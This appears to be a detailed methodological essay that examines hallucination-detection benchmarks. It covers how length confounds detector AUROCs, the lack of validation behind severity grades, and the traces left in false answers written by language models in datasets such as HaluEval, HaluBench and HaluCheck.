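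Conflict of this kind could raise the matrix entropy of a contradictory reply, but it does not explain why an incomplete reply, which contains no conflict, scores below almost every correct one. Length explains both results. Raimondi and colleagues also acknowledge that their count cannot exceed the number of tokens and that long or complex texts could raise it even when they contain no errors.

### Length in real answers

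Length also influences detectors on natural errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the Yeats study, and from a Mistral model. One detector, *effective rank*, is closely related to matrix entropy, and its correlation with answer length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. On Llama's answers, its AUROC averaged 0.678 across three datasets, compared with 0.671 for answer length alone.

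The hidden score, which *The Illusion of Progress* calls LogDet, correlated much more weakly with length (−0.19 for Llama and 0.31 for Mistral). Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain its AUROC of 0.00 on repeated replies, and the near-copies probably matter more. Its AUROC on Llama's natural answers was only 0.51 to 0.54, so neither of its extreme values on the benchmark carries over to natural answers.

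Wrong answers in that study tended to be longer than right ones. *HalluCXR* (2026), which examines models that describe chest X-rays, found the same pattern. Length alone predicted whether a response contained a hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782, and 97.3% of the responses in the longest fifth contained one. For narrow questions with uniformly short answers, the AUROC was only 0.449, slightly below chance. In the Yeats dataset, by contrast, an incomplete reply is always shorter than the correct reply to the same question. A detector that learned from this corruption to distrust short texts would do badly on real answers when the wrong ones tend to be longer.

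One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) did this with RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. For one model, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. But within each fifth, length predicted hallucinations with an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

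Some detectors pass this test. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides its test examples into four equal groups by length and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for its own detector across the groups. The AUROC was 0.865 on the longest tenth of examples, but that tenth contained only 31 examples.

Research on *uncertainty quantification* tries to measure how unsure a model is of its answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) formally analyzes the general problem in benchmarks that label answers automatically. Labelling errors unrelated to a detector's score add noise but favor no detector, whereas the AUROC is systematically too high or too low if the errors and the score both depend on length. The Yeats dataset has no such errors because its builder defines the labels, but for repetition and truncation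 the label also determines how the length changes. A statistic that depends on length therefore gets an extreme AUROC even if it cannot detect contradiction.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

A simple test would repeat the correct answer. With four statements each time, the builder could vary whether the numbers are right and whether they agree:

| Numbers in the reply | Is any number wrong? | Do the statements conflict? |
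|---|---|---|
| 2438, 2438, 2438, 2438 | No | No |
| 2441, 2441, 2441, 2441 | Yes | No |
| 2441, 2430, 2445, 2438 | Yes | Yes |

If matrix entropy rises with contradiction, only the last version should score much higher than a single correct statement. If it rises with length, all three should. The second version matters because a false statement can be coherent, as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) points out. Two conflicting answers to a multiplication problem cannot both be right, so the template's incoherent replies always contain a falsehood too, and only a consistently wrong reply can separate falsehood from contradiction.

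*The Illusion of Progress* describes a similar experiment on ROUGE, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference. Many studies use ROUGE to decide which answers are wrong. When the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts, the detector seemed to improve, with its AUROC on one dataset rising from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

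For truncation, the builder could put the number first, as in "2438 is the answer to 'What is 46 × 53?'." This sentence also has 41 characters, but cutting it to 70% keeps the number. If the hidden score still rose as much as before, the missing answer could not be the cause. The builder could also compare an incomplete reply with a complete one of the same length, padding the shorter one with neutral words. Both replies would need the end-of-text token, because a marker found only in the incomplete replies would reveal the label.

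Perturbation normalization partly controls for length, because the altered copies have nearly the same length as the reply being tested. It would remove most of the effect of length for a repeated reply, but it cannot work on the incomplete replies, which have no number left to change.

### Earlier stress tests with the same corruptions

Researchers had already used repetition and truncation to test *text-quality metrics*, programs that grade translations, summaries and other writing. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether these metrics give lower scores to human-written texts that have been damaged in controlled ways. It also varies the amount of damage, and a metric fails if its score does not keep falling as the damage increases. For example, a summary that has lost 20% of its text should score lower than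 one that has lost 10%.

Many popular metrics, including ROUGE and some versions of BERTScore, failed the truncation test on at least one kind of text. BERTScore uses a language model's word vectors to compare a text with a reference written by a person. It calculates *precision*, which is how much of the text the reference supports, and *recall*, which is how much of the reference the text covers. Truncating a news summary lowered recall but raised precision, so the combined score did not fall. He et al. suggest this happened because different summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end. They recommend reporting precision and recall separately or giving recall more weight.

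The same metrics passed the truncation test on single-sentence translations, which differed from the reference by only a few words. Whether a metric detected missing text therefore depended on the dataset as well as the metric. Similarly, the AUROCs for incomplete replies depend on how uniform the questions are.

Metrics based on the probability a language model assigns to a text failed the repetition test, because these models can assign high probability to repetitive text. Such a metric may score four copies of a sentence higher than one.

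These tests differ from the Yeats experiment in what counts as a failure. A summary that loses its ending is worse than the original, so a metric that misses the loss has failed, but a hallucination detector that doesn't flag an unfinished sentence has arguably made no mistake. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial errors do not cover real errors well.

### Contradictions in ordinary replies

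*Beyond Correctness* (2026) marks a contradiction within one reply only if two passages make incompatible claims about the same thing under the same conditions, and the reply does not withdraw either claim or present one as an alternative. Giving two values for the same number or date counts, as does reasoning that leads to one answer and ends with another. In one example, a reply identifies a bronze vessel as a *zun* and then gives *ding* as its final answer.

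By this standard, the template's incoherent replies are contradictions even though the last number is correct, because nothing in them retracts the earlier statements. If a reply continued "That was a mistake. The answer is 2438", it would be a self-correction, not a contradiction. The template contains no self-corrections, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector can distinguish them from contradictions.

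The contradictions in the template are also unusually easy to see. *RankJudge* (2026), a program that generates test conversations, is designed to avoid such obvious cases. It instructs the assistant to contradict an earlier turn by changing a qualifier, such as by turning "primary factor" into "one of several factors", and not to repeat the earlier claim word for word just before contradicting it. A reader has to compare the meanings to find the contradiction. A statistic that detects near-copies would find none here.

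Language models often miss contradictions when asked to find them or to reason from conflicting statements. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects on an imaginary map and let them either infer a relation between two objects or point out the conflict. Over 380 samples, GPT-4o pointed out the conflict 15% of the time, Llama-3-8B 9.5% and the reasoning model o4-mini 99%. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models found contradictions within a single document 0.6% to 45.6% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. They did better when the conflict was between two documents.

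Newer small models still struggle to detect corrupted reasoning. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) planted contradictions in chains of reasoning, and all five of the small instruction-tuned models it tested scored zero at detecting them. They seem to have simply continued the chain. Reasoning models did better, but none reached 95%.

These results make it less likely that matrix entropy measures contradiction. If Llama-3-8B seldom reports a conflict between simple statements, an AUROC of 0.99 from the hidden states of a closely related model probably reflects something easier to detect, such as length. This argument is only suggestive, because a model's hidden states can contain information that the model does not use in its answers.

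Many natural errors also involve no contradiction. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. As models grew larger, these errors remained as common or became more common, while inconsistent errors declined. All four types of detector it tested performed poorly on them. These errors resemble the version of the control that the benchmark leaves out, in which every statement gives 2441.

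### Loops, cut-offs and omissions

The closest natural match to the template's repetition is a loop, in which a model writes the same words again and again. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) measures such repetition from the text alone, using the share of repeated word sequences and the amount of information the text contains. A loop tends to repeat the same content, whereas the template changes the number each time. If the correct answer were 2438, a reply that repeated "The answer is 2438" fifty times would still be true.

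Natural truncation usually happens when a reply reaches a token limit before the model produces an end-of-text token. The benchmark adds this token to its truncated answers, which makes them look like replies that the model ended itself. The software that enforces the limit can also record that it cut off a reply, so an operator doesn't need a detector to find natural truncations.

A more serious form of incompleteness is a finished reply that leaves out something the user asked for. Under the grading rules in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), missing required content counts as a failure to follow instructions, and contradictions fall under a separate rule. Suppose someone asks for both 46 × 53 and 46 × 51, and the model replies only that 46 × 53 is 2438. This is true and reads as a complete sentence, so a judge can detect the omission only by comparing the reply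 with the question. The template's cuts never test this comparison because they always break off mid-sentence.

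## Severity levels

Yeats and colleagues call a level 3 error more severe than a level 1 error. The word "severe" could refer to at least four different things:

- **Size of the edit:** how many characters, words or sentences the builder changed.
- **Difficulty of detection:** how often a particular detector or reader misses the error.
- **Distance from the truth:** how far the meaning of the false answer is from that of the correct one.
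- **Harm:** what could happen to someone who acts on the answer.

Take an invented instruction for a medicine: "Take 5 mg once a day. The drug was first sold in 1987." The following changes show that the four can come apart:

| New wording | Size of the edit | Would a careful reader notice? | Distance from the truth | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg once a day | One character | Only by knowing the usual dose | Ten times the dose | An overdose |
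| Take 5 kg once a day | One character | Yes, at once | A million times the dose | Almost none, because nobody could do it |
| First sold in 1937 | One character | Only by knowing the drug's history | 50 years | None |
| Take one 5 mg dose every 24 hours | Most of the sentence | There is no error to notice | None | None |

Medical research also shows that harmful errors can be hard to detect. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) studied *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade medical answers. They had another model insert one error into each answer and compared the grades before and after. In one case, the grader could not tell a safe dose from one wrong by a factor of a hundred. Clinical reviewers agreed that wrong doses could change a patient's treatment, but these were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. A rubric's author can hardly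 list every number an answer might get wrong.

Difficulty also depends on the detector. On pairs where the rubric scores tied, Farrow and colleagues tried a different method that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. Wrong doses were among the errors it caught best, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers.

*Tone Matters* (2026), a study of models that describe images, uses "severity" in yet another sense, to mean how confident and specific a fabrication is, as rated by a language model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) objects more generally that taxonomies of hallucination classify only the text, so a false claim that a user notices and ignores gets the same label as one the user acts on.

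### The template levels as a scale

Dividing the template's offsets for wrong numbers by the correct answers gives these relative errors:

| Level | Product | Year between 1750 and 2000 | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% to 0.6% | 0.05% to 0.3% | 8% to 33% |
| 2 | 0.3% to 6% | 0.3% to 1.1% | 17% to 67% |
| 3 | 3% to 62% | 1% to 3% | 25% to 100% |

In relative terms, even the smallest level 1 error in a count is larger than any level 3 error in a modern year. The levels also overlap within a domain. Adding 1 to a count of 3 is a level 1 error of 33%, while adding 3 to a count of 12 is a level 3 error of 25%.

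Percentages are a poor measure for dates, however, because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary. Fifty years is 2.8% of 1777, but about a fifth of the time since then. A historian might care more about whether the wrong year falls in the right period. The Revolutionary War lasted from 1775 to 1783, so nearly every level 2 error already moves the Battle of Saratoga outside the war.

The five types of error have no common unit of severity. A product that is wrong by hundreds and a reply that loses 30% of its length are both level 3, but there is no reason to think they are equally bad.

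Within a type, a higher level is not always more harmful either. An incomplete reply lacks the number at all three levels, so the user is no worse off at level 3 than at level 1. For irrelevant replies, lower levels may be more harmful. Someone who asks for 46 × 51 and skims the reply might take 2438 as the answer, but wouldn't mistake the year of a Revolutionary War battle for it.

A larger error in a multiplication answer could do more damage, but the user is also more likely to catch it. The correct answer to 46 × 53 is 2,438. A user who estimates it as 50 × 50, or 2,500, would probably notice an answer of 3,400 but not one of 2,441.

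### What the rise in AUROC shows

The AUROCs for wrong numbers generally rise with severity level, which is evidence that the statistics respond more strongly to larger offsets within a domain. The last-digit clue cannot explain the rise, because it helps a detector about equally at all three levels.

But the rise does not show that a level means the same thing in different domains. The hidden score has an AUROC of 0.88 on level 1 products, which are wrong by less than 1%, and only 0.53 on level 3 counts, which are wrong by at least 25%. AUROC therefore does not measure severity, because it is higher for errors like being off by 1 in a product of 2,438 than for more severe errors like reporting a count of 12 as 9.

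Even within multiplication, the statistics may depend on the number of wrong digits rather than numerical distance, because larger offsets also change more digits, on average about 1.5 at level 1, 2.5 at level 2 and 3.3 at level 3. A builder could separate the two explanations by changing only one digit in each answer. If the correct answer is 2438, then 2439, 2448, 2538 and 3438 each have one wrong digit but are off by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If the AUROC still rose along this series, the number of wrong digits could not explain the rise. The position of the wrong digit still might, since an early digit affects the hidden states of everything after it.

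Using the rise in AUROC to justify the levels would also be circular. If "severe" means easy to detect, more severe errors have higher AUROCs by definition. If "severe" means far from the truth or harmful, someone has to measure severity without the detector. Yeats and colleagues chose the ranges themselves and report no human ratings of them.

### Grades drawn at random

When a language model writes the false answers, the builder can specify their severity in the prompt. Thoresen and Smart (2026) did this in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* for MultiWikiQHalluA, a dataset of correct and false answers to questions about Wikipedia articles in 215 languages. For each question, they drew an intensity between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15 to favor subtle errors. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the correct answer at that intensity.

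The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* determine the two parameters of the distribution, *α* and *β*:

*α* + *β* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*σ*² − 1 = (0.2 × 0.8)/0.0225 − 1 ≈ 6.11

Since the mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*), *α* is about 1.22 and *β* about 4.89. These values give the share of answers in each of the five bands:

| Intensity | Kind of error requested | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Very subtle and hard to detect | 58% |
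| 0.2 to 0.4 | Noticeable but plausible | 31% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Obviously incorrect | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | A significant change of meaning | Under 2% |
| Above 0.8 | A complete contradiction of the original | Under 0.1% |

Each language has 5,000 false answers, so only about three of them would fall in the top band.

The first three bands describe how easy the error is to notice, while the last two describe how much it changes the meaning, so the tenfold dose belongs in both the first band and the fourth. Short answers are also hard to sort into five bands. If the correct answer is a single year, for example, any other year contradicts it completely.

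Thoresen and Smart do not report checking whether GPT-5-mini followed the intensity it was given. The recorded number is therefore the requested intensity, and the actual error could be milder or more serious.

*SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) also assigned severity levels at random. GPT-4o-mini corrupted paragraphs from research papers at one of three *noise levels*. Level 1 should barely affect the core meaning, level 2 should mislead an inattentive reader, and level 3 should distort the meaning substantially. Under the level 1 instructions, the paragraph should remain "coherent and truthful", but the dataset still labels it a hallucination.

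Hossain and colleagues' method of choosing examples may have made the mild errors more severe. GPT-4o-mini wrote five versions of each paragraph, and they scored each version by its similarity to the original and to the paper's abstract, and by its *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected the wording is to a language model. For hallucinations, they kept the version with the lowest total. This favors versions that differ more from the original, even when the instructions asked for a subtle change. Paragraphs with less noise were still more similar to their originals, so the levels have some order.

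### Grades based on the amount of false text

Hossain and colleagues gave each corrupted paragraph a second label for the extent of the change. A *token-level* hallucination replaces a few words, a *sentence-level* one replaces a few sentences, and a *paragraph-level* one changes the whole paragraph so that it no longer fits the paper. Separate labels for extent and noise are useful because a researcher can vary one while holding the other fixed.

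More false text was not always easier to detect. The following table shows how often three of the six models they tested recognized each kind of hallucination:

| Model | Token-level | Sentence-level | Paragraph-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 35.5% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.8% | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.6% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

Four of the six models, including Qwen3-14B, did best on sentence-level hallucinations. Three of those four did worst on the paragraph-level ones.

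In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) controlled the amount of false text by replacing one to five sentences in five-sentence summaries with false versions written by GPT-4o. They used 51 summaries of customer-service conversations at a travel company. Some false sentences changed a fact, such as the price of a booking, and others added an unsupported claim, such as a comparison between that price and the cost of an iPhone.

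Several language models then scored the summaries on this scale:

- **5:** The source supports everything in the summary.
- **4:** The source does not support one minor item, but this would not harm the reader's experience.
- **3:** The source does not support several items, but none would harm the reader's experience.
- **2:** One or more items are false, and at least some would harm the reader's experience.
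- **1:** Most or all of the content is false and would harm the reader's experience.

Scores from 5 to 3 depend on the number of errors, but the difference between 3 and 2 also depends on how harmful the errors are. A summary with one wrong price could score 2, while one with several harmless additions scores 3.

GPT-4's average scores fell as the number of false sentences increased:

| False sentences | Changed facts | Added facts |
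|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 1 | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

One changed fact lowered the score about as much as two added ones, so the amount of false text did not determine the score. The scorer also mattered. When Claude 3 Haiku scored the summaries, changing a fact in each of the five sentences lowered the average only from 5.00 to 4.65.

In a separate test on single sentences, Jing and colleagues treated 1 as the right score for every false sentence, however small the change. One sentence described a room as "mostly sound proof" instead of "sound proof". GPT-4 gave it 4, which is reasonable under the rubric but counts as an error of three points. GPT-4 gave 5 to another sentence, in which GPT-4o had reversed the meaning by adding "not" to a statement that a card charge would be dropped automatically.

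### Grades based on which models are fooled

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades false answers by difficulty. A language model wrote false answers to 10,000 questions about medical research. Three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then compared each false answer with the correct one and chose the more accurate. A false answer that fooled all three models is "hard", one that fooled two is "medium", and one that fooled one is "easy". If no version passed the checks after repeated attempts, the program kept the version most similar to the correct answer and labelled it "easy".

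MedHallu's tiers run in the opposite direction to the template's levels. Its top tier contains the errors that are hardest to detect, while the template's level 3 wrong numbers are generally the easiest.

Pandit and colleagues later tested the same three models as detectors. The models' F1 scores were 0.33 to 0.35 lower on hard answers than on easy ones, partly because hard answers were defined as those that had already fooled these models. Hard answers were also harder for some models that weren't used to set the tiers. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 fell by 0.31, but the F1 of OpenBioLLM, a medical model that did poorly on every tier, fell by only 0.01.

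A hard answer can also become easy when the detector has more information. Without the relevant medical text, Gemma2-9B had an F1 of 0.35 on hard answers and 0.69 on easy ones. When it received the text, its F1 on hard answers rose to 0.76.

How difficult a false answer was to detect was only weakly related to how close it was in meaning to the correct answer. Pandit and colleagues generated 50 false answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings. Groups containing answers that fooled the models had an average similarity to the correct answer of 0.715, compared with 0.696 for the other groups, where the maximum is 1. The difference was small but statistically significant.

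The tiers also don't measure harm. About 76% of MedHallu's false answers belong to a category for misunderstood questions. In the example for this category, someone asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the reply explains that vitamin C is water-soluble. This reply is unhelpful, but much less dangerous than one that gives a wrong dose.

### What a validated scale would need

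None of these five datasets comes with reported human ratings of its severity grades:

| Source | What sets the grade | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Yeats and colleagues | Fixed rules chosen by the builders | No ratings reported |
| Thoresen and Smart | A random draw included in a model's instructions | No ratings reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | Random assignment of extent and noise level | The extent and the explanation of the change, but not the noise level |
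| Jing and colleagues | The number of false sentences, or a model's score | No ratings reported |
| Pandit and colleagues | The votes of three models | No ratings reported |

Hossain and colleagues came closest to testing the severity levels. Three annotators judged whether each change matched its label and explanation, with agreement coefficients of 0.895 and 0.913 on two groups of examples, but they were not asked whether a level 3 change was worse than a level 1 change. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, two native speakers per language checked the presence and type of each hallucination. They saw the original and edited texts but not the intended label, and a study of severity could use the same precaution.

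When one model produces all the severity ratings, high agreement shows that the model is consistent, not that people would agree with its ratings. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of speech recognition errors, reports an agreement coefficient above 0.79 for its minor, moderate and severe grades, but GPT-4o mini produced all the ratings by judging each case five times.

Raters also need to know which kind of severity to judge. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that automatic severity scores matched human judgments more closely when weighted by risk. This suggests that people consider possible harm even when asked only about severity. Asking separately how far an answer is from the truth and how much harm it could cause would make the results easier to interpret.

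Agreement about harm can be weak even among professionals. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers in the study by Farrow and colleagues, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change diagnosis or treatment, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers. If each reviewer had said yes at random 80.3% of the time, they would have agreed on

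0.803² + 0.197² = 68.4%

of them. The agreement coefficient is therefore only about 0.03, although such coefficients tend to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other. Disagreement was concentrated in four of the thirteen error types, including invented evidence and overconfidence. Without these, the reviewers agreed on 84% of the answers.

The first test of a severity scale should compare errors of one type on the same question. If the correct answer is 2438, raters could see the corrupted answers 2441, 2485 and 2126 in random order and rank them by distance from 2438, then by the harm each could do in a stated situation. If their rankings usually match the levels assigned by the benchmark's builder, the levels have a meaningful order for that type of error.

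Comparing severity between types is harder because it depends on how someone uses the reply. A person copying products into a spreadsheet would notice a missing number but might not notice one that is wrong by 3. If raters cannot agree on whether "probably 2438" is worse than 2441, or whether a missing answer is worse than a wrong one, the builder should report each type separately instead of averaging all the level 3 results.

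## False answers written by a language model, and the traces they carry

A template can corrupt only an answer that fits its slots. Shifting a number, for example, can't make a correct explanation of gene editing false, so benchmark builders who want errors in ordinary prose usually ask a language model to write them. They give the model a question, the correct answer and an instruction to falsify it, then filter the results for plausibility.

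### Asking ChatGPT for plausible falsehoods

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, set the pattern for this method. They took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, and processed each one in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the question, the correct answer and the relevant passage. The instruction casts it as a "hallucination answer generator" and asks for an answer that sounds plausible but is false.
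2. The instruction describes four ways to go wrong: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support. It includes examples, such as changing "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70".
3. ChatGPT writes two false answers, one after reading the whole instruction at once and the other after a conversation that teaches it the instruction in parts.
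4. ChatGPT then acts as a judge. It sees examples in which a correct answer beats a false one, and has to choose the better of its own two false answers. The winner goes into the benchmark.

Li and colleagues did the same for 10,000 dialogue replies and 10,000 news summaries. They also collected 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, and people found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5%). The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the researchers kept only the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most.

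In the main test, a model sees either the correct or the false answer, chosen at random, and decides whether it contains a hallucination. ChatGPT was right on 62.6% of the question-answering examples. When it could compare the false answer with the correct one, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, about the same as guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that the false answers resemble the correct ones too closely for the model to tell them apart.

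The instruction also limits a false answer to about five words more than the correct one. This is strict for a paragraph but loose for HotpotQA, where the correct answer can be a single word such as "Conservative". One HaluEval question asks which city two skyscrapers are in. The correct answer is "New York City", while the false answer is a 13-word sentence that names both buildings and puts them in Albany. If many false answers are full sentences and many correct ones are short phrases, a detector can do well by flagging sentences.

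### HaluBench and its small edits

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, asked for smaller changes. Their benchmark, HaluBench, tests whether a detector can tell if an answer agrees with a supplied document. They started from four question-answering datasets, which cover company accounts, COVID-19, medical research and general reading comprehension. They gave GPT-4o a question, its correct answer and the supporting text, and told it to change the answer subtly so that it still looked valid but was wrong according to the text. GPT-4o returned the new answer with a note of what it had changed.

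One document describes an American football game in which Kansas City kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams kicked a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the false answer is "Rams". The word "Rams" doesn't look wrong by itself, so a detector has to find and compare the two distances.

Ravi and colleagues edited the answers to 500 questions from each dataset and left the answers to 500 other questions unchanged. The correct and false answers therefore belong to different questions, so the benchmark lacks the matched pairs that make a template set useful for controlled comparison.

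The rest of HaluBench comes from existing benchmarks:

| Source | Examples | Origin of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four question-answering datasets | 4,000 | GPT-4o's edits |
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT, on instruction |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Natural errors (160 examples) |

Only 6% of the examples are natural model output, a proportion that matters later for another study's conclusions.

The researchers also trained a detector, called Lynx, by fine-tuning Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, many with answers edited in the same way. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label. For the edited answers, it could see what had been changed but had to explain the error without referring to the edit. The table gives accuracy before and after this training:

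| Part of HaluBench | Llama-3-70B | Lynx |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (edited) | 69.4% | 86.4% |
| COVID-19 (edited) | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Medical research (edited) | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| Company accounts (edited) | 72.7% | 81.4% |
| HaluEval | 87.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth (natural) | 83.8% | 80.2% |

Training raised accuracy most on the edited answers and lowered it on the natural ones, even though the training data included some RAGTruth examples. Of the 900 RAGTruth examples, 740 contain no hallucination, so a program that approved every answer would score 82.2%, higher than Lynx's score.

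The improvement on company accounts is encouraging because Lynx had not trained on that dataset. But GPT-4o edited those answers with the same instruction it used for the training data, so Lynx may have learned partly how to compare an answer with a document and partly how GPT-4o edits. Testing Lynx on another model's edits would help separate the two.

### Matching the style of correct answers

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove differences in style while writing the false answers. A detector trained on their data should then have to learn about the errors themselves. They worked with three sets of dialogues and began by having a language model describe how the correct replies were written:

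1. Divide the correct replies into batches.
2. Ask the model to list the style features of each batch, such as tone and length.
3. Pool the lists, divide them into new batches and ask the model to merge similar features.
4. Repeat the merging until only a short list remains.

This list becomes guidelines for the model that writes the false replies. The model's instructions also describe the error to make and give one example. Xie and colleagues used three kinds of error: a nonsensical reply, a reply that confuses one entity with another, and irrelevant content. They also had to give the model a suitable role to play, because safety training can make models refuse to write falsehoods.

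The model writes three candidates for each kind of error. A judge then scores each candidate from 1 to 10, with higher scores for being more hallucinated and more plausible, and the highest-scoring candidate is kept. Scoring avoids a weakness of direct comparison, where a model may favor an answer because of its position in the list.

To check the result, Xie and colleagues measured how far the false replies were, as a group, from the correct ones. Two of their measures use embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and the third compares how word frequencies are distributed. The averages of the three measures are as follows, with lower values meaning that the two groups are more alike:

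| Dialogue set | With style guidelines | Without them | HaluEval's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.256 | 0.291 | 0.362 |
| ReDial | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.237 |
| SalesBot | 0.398 | 0.427 | 0.418 |

The guidelines reduced the average distance by a modest 7% to 12%. HaluEval's method produced replies closer to the correct ones in two of the three sets when only word frequencies were compared. An average distance also can't show whether a trained classifier could still separate the groups, since one telltale phrase might be enough.

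Detectors trained on these replies reached an average F1 of 0.938 on new replies from the same model that wrote their training examples. But each dataset has three false replies for every correct one. If the test data kept this ratio, a detector that flagged every reply as false would already have an F1 of 0.857.

### Three generators and a bilingual benchmark

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluCheck, a much larger benchmark built in a similar way, with about 42,000 pairs of correct and false examples in English and Chinese. Qiu and colleagues manufactured the errors because natural ones are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label.

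An initial study of which parts of real model output tend to be false found high error rates for numbers and dates. This led to three kinds of change: giving one entity another's attributes, altering a number, and inventing a detail. In Wikipedia passages, a program picks the names and numbers for a language model to change. For question-answering data, the model receives the question, a correct and an incorrect answer, and any supporting evidence. In both cases, the model makes the changes at one of three levels, from obvious to subtle.

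Three large models from different developers, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick, share the writing. All three then score every example for qualities such as fluency and coherence, and the benchmark includes only examples that each model rates highly enough. This process is meant to keep any one model's habits from dominating the data.

The benchmark also includes records of *agents*, which are language models that plan and use tools over several steps. In one, a database returns an author's ID as 5, but the altered record has the agent report 8. The model that makes the change also has to rewrite the later steps to keep the record coherent.

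To check fluency, Qiu and colleagues compared the perplexity of the true and false texts. In Chinese, the averages were almost equal, at 16.67 and 16.74. In English, they were 11.05 and 12.14, which the researchers consider close enough to suggest that the changes look natural. A detector could still use the 10% gap in English. Some of that gap may come from the factual errors themselves, because a model that has learned the true date can give a false one a lower probability, but awkward phrasing would also raise perplexity. An AUROC would show how well perplexity separates individual texts, which the averages do not.

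The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected errors in English text with 84.9% accuracy, counting each "uncertain" answer as half right. Most other models scored between 50% and 70%.

Qiu and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen models on 5,000 pairs. Both improved on the benchmark's own test set and on Chinese text from another benchmark, but got worse on English text and agent records from other sources. The English text came from HaluEval questions with new false answers that a language model had been told to write, so training on one set of model-written errors does not always help with another. The researchers suspect the drop came from differences in the kinds of error and the complexity of the context, but the models may also have learned patterns particular to the three generators.

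### What builders gain and lose

A benchmark builder can use a language model to corrupt nearly any text. The false answer can be a paragraph of medical advice or a faulty plan, and the error can lie in the reasoning rather than in a single number. The false answers are also much more varied than 550 copies of one sentence.

Researchers have less control over what changes when a language model writes the false answers. HaluCheck's example of a subtle change is an article about the song "There! I've Said It Again". The model altered five details, such as the year and the catalogue number, and added a 25-word clause claiming that *Variety* magazine had "explicitly confirmed" the song's ranking. If a detector flags the article, nobody can tell which of the six changes triggered it, or whether it reacted only to the style of the new clause. In a template set, the correct and corrupted replies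 can differ only in one number, such as 2438 versus 2441.

Labels also become less certain, because a model may make a change that leaves the answer true or fail to make the change it describes. In HaluBench, experts agreed with 94% of 200 sampled labels. In HaluCheck, people judged about 98% of the individual changes to English text valid, compared with 92% of those to English agent records and 84% of those to Chinese agent records. A detector that was right about every example would therefore still be marked wrong wherever the label was wrong.

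### How a construction trace gives away the label

The last digits of wrong products are a small construction trace, because they give a clue to the label without anyone checking the answer. False answers written by a model can carry more such traces, because the model generates every word. They may be longer than the correct answers, or contain phrases typical of the model when people wrote the correct ones. The invented clause about *Variety* has both problems.

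Benchmark builders can look for traces with a *text-only baseline*, a simple classifier trained on the answers alone, without the questions or documents, using features such as length and word counts. The classifier cannot check facts, so an AUROC well above 0.5 on answers it has not seen means that the text itself helps predict the labels. Any other detector could be using the same clues, so its score is impressive only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline.

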